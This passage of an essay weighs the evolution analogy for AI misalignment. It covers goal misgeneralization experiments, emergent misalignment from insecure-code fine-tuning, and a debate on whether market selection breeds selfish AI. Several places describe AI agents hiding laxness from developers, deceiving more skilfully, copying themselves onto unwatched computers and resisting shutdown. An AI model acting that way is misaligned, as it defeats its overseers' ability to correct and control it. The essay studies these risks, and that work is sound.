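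The stronger reply is that the argument doesn't depend on evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that a low error doesn't reveal how a network achieved it, so we can't confidently predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. The red-door agent shows why Pope's advice isn't sufficient. Its training rewarded only good actions, but two goals explained those actions equally well.

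Critics can still argue that developers needn't guess which goal a network has learned. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue that presents both sides, one speaker points out that people constantly and successfully train networks to do very specific tasks. That is good evidence of how networks will behave on inputs like those in training. The disagreement is about inputs on which the intended goal and its proxies would lead to different behavior, and experiments can supply such inputs.

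### Networks that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe an experiment similar to the red-door maze. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the team put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still dodged obstacles skilfully, so they had kept their abilities but used them to reach the wrong place. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

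This experiment supports the claim that training on one objective can produce behaviour aimed at another. It involved no genome and no reward for a bad action, so Pope's objection to the evolutionary example doesn't apply. It also supports his optimism in one respect, because a modest change to the training data mostly fixed the problem. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to tell apart.

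In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

This result also shows training affecting behaviour far beyond its task, but it fits Pope's account better than CoinRun does. The training examples were bad actions, and the model seems to have learned something general from them about what kind of assistant to be. The result is therefore weaker evidence that training on good behaviour will produce bad goals.

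Neither result shows that the network contains a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A CoinRun agent might represent the end of the level and plan a route there, or it might just tend to move right. Both kinds of agent would behave alike in ordinary levels, and the difference would matter most for a system capable enough to find new routes to a goal.

### Whether evolution failed at all

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison between evolution and training but rejects the usual reading of it. He argues that the outcome should be judged by evolution's own measure. If that measure is something like the number of copies of human genes, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. In his view, it doesn't matter that individuals use contraception or seldom think about their genes. He argues that if AI served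 human aims as well as human brains have served human genes, the result would be a spectacular success.

He adds that failure would have left traces. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations. We have found none, but we would also find none if hardly any other species had ever become intelligent enough to build one, which seems at least as likely. We also can't infer much about the odds from a single success, especially since we wouldn't be here to consider the question if our own species had failed.

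The main reply, in the comments on his essay, is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than larger numbers. Suppose a gene lets its carriers leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but causes everyone to leave fewer as it spreads. If a share *p* of the population carries it, let each non-carrier leave 1.05 − 0.2*p* offspring.

| Share carrying the gene | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Average |
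|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The gene goes from 1% to 99% in about 96 generations, even though it turns a population growing by 5% per generation into one shrinking by 6%. Selection within a species therefore favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows, so the number of people alive doesn't show whether human goals match what selection favours. People who could have more children but choose not to are passing up a chance to increase their genes' share.

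Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, which limits genes that destroy their own population, and that humans do well on any reasonable measure. His critics reply that most selection happens within species. I think they are right about the measure, but their reply only partly answers him. He has shown that an agent's goals can differ from the objective that produced it without ruining the result, at least so far.

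The size of the mismatch is also unclear. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that passing on one's traits is what spreading one's genes means in evolutionary terms, and that most people want a future with people like themselves in it. It also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today if it had distracted people from building an industrial civilisation, though that would be hard to test. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* disagrees, maintaining that parents don't fundamentally care whether their children have genomes, but it concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's genetic fitness, since evolution would probably have found such a change.

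These positions are compatible if we distinguish goals from results. People seem to value things that have usually led to descendants, and those things have worked well so far. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will keep working once technology offers better substitutes, and past results can't settle that question.

### What artificial life could measure

Human evolution happened only once, but researchers can rerun simulations, which makes them a natural place to test the disputed steps.

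To test Pope's distinction directly, researchers could evolve agents in one world that, like Polyworld's, inherit a process for learning during their lives. They could then move some trained adults to a second world and raise newborns with the same genomes there. Pope's account predicts that the newborns will differ more from the original population than the transplanted adults do. If the adults changed just as much, his distinction would matter less.

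Existing simulations provide more evidence about behaviour than about goals. Bejjani and colleagues evolved miners that an observer could describe as wanting food and water, but the miners' networks might just have produced a few fixed responses to hunger, thirst and the compass. The experiment didn't test whether they did.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Artificial life shows that this inference can be misleading. Observers of Ostrowski's populations could easily have mistaken OR for part of the objective, and those organisms had no goals.

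An older experiment comes closer to measuring an internal goal. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators and obstacles. Each creature inherited two small networks. One chose actions and learned during the creature's life. The other stayed fixed for life and rated how good the current situation was. The action network learned only from these ratings, because food and injury carried no reward of their own. If a creature inherited a network that rated predators as good, it would learn to approach them.

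In Ackley and Littman's design, a researcher can read the standard that guides a creature's learning separately from the behaviour it produces, and can compare that standard with what helps the creature reproduce. The argument from evolution is about the gap between the two. But Ackley and Littman built the division between judging and acting into every creature, so their design can't show whether selection would produce an internal standard in a network that starts without one.

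A method used on trained networks could reveal whether an evolved agent represents food, a mate or a safe place as something to reach. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. It identified eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location and showed that altering them could partly control where the agent went. The results of such a test would be easier to interpret in a small evolved network than in a large language model, and the experimenter could repeat it across many independent lineages.

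### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and armies is itself a form of natural selection. He claims that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. This argument concerns the market in which people build AI systems, so it doesn't depend on what training does inside a network.

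Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They are close to Dennett's, but instead of replication they require only that later versions resemble earlier ones. That condition holds when a company adjusts an old model to make a new one or copies a rival's successful design.

Hendrycks expects competition to favor AI agents with weaker restraints. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that an agent with the rule "never break the law" has, and a few more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it will do better when they are useful. Companies that need to keep up will then adopt such agents and supervise them less. He accepts that enough coordination between companies and countries could stop this.

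He defines selfishness very broadly, to include any behaviour that spreads a system's information at others' expense, whatever the system intends. He says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes his prediction easier to fulfil, but also less alarming than it would be if selfishness meant a drive to deceive people or seize power.

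The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Boudry (2025) summarises their case in *The Selfish Machine*. The conditions don't specify whether selection is blind or directed by people. Dogs meet them, since they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, yet breeders have made most dogs friendly by rarely breeding those that attack people. For Boudry, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI is still domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release, and mostly want helpful ones.

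Boudry also denies that ruthless companies must make ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Countries competing for military power also don't want weapons that disobey them.

This argument answers the claim that competition alone breeds selfishness, but it works less well for faults that buyers can't see. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can select only on visible traits, while nature acts on the whole organism. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. A developer who removes every openly deceptive model may be left with honest models, or with some that deceive more skilfully. Breeders' control over dogs is also incomplete after thousands of years, and Boudry concedes that livestock still resist slaughter.

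A small calculation shows how much direction is needed. Suppose users copy lax agents 1.2 times as often as strict ones. In each generation, developers retrain a share *c* of the lax agents so that they become strict. If *p* is the share of agents that are lax, the share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{1.2\,(1-c)\,p}{1 + 0.2\,p}$$

| Lax agents retrained per generation | Long-run share of lax agents |
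|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 17% or more | 0 |

Weak direction by developers leaves a mixture of agents, while stronger direction eliminates the lax ones even though users still prefer them. But if developers retrain 20% of lax agents and half of those only learn to hide their laxness, just 10% are actually corrected, and the lax share settles at 40% instead of zero. Whether Hendrycks or Boudry is closer to the truth therefore depends on how strongly users prefer lax agents and how often developers correct laxness rather than teach agents to hide it. Neither has measured these quantities.

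The conditions for selection don't all hold equally in 2026:

| Condition | Does it hold for AI systems? |
|---|---|
| Copying | Yes. Developers copy weights exactly, adapt old models and reuse data and designs |
| Variation | Yes. Many companies offer different models, and customers adapt them further |
| Unequal spread | Yes. People use some models far more than others |
| Competition without human choice | Mostly no. People decide which models to train, release, buy and withdraw |

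The last condition can be partly met. Boudry calls house cats only partly domesticated, because many choose their own mates. AI systems would move in that direction if they chose which successors to train, or copied themselves onto computers that nobody was watching. In that case, Boudry agrees with Hendrycks. He writes that if superintelligent systems competed with one another and the most ruthless ones survived and reproduced, they might well evolve a desire to dominate and resist being switched off.
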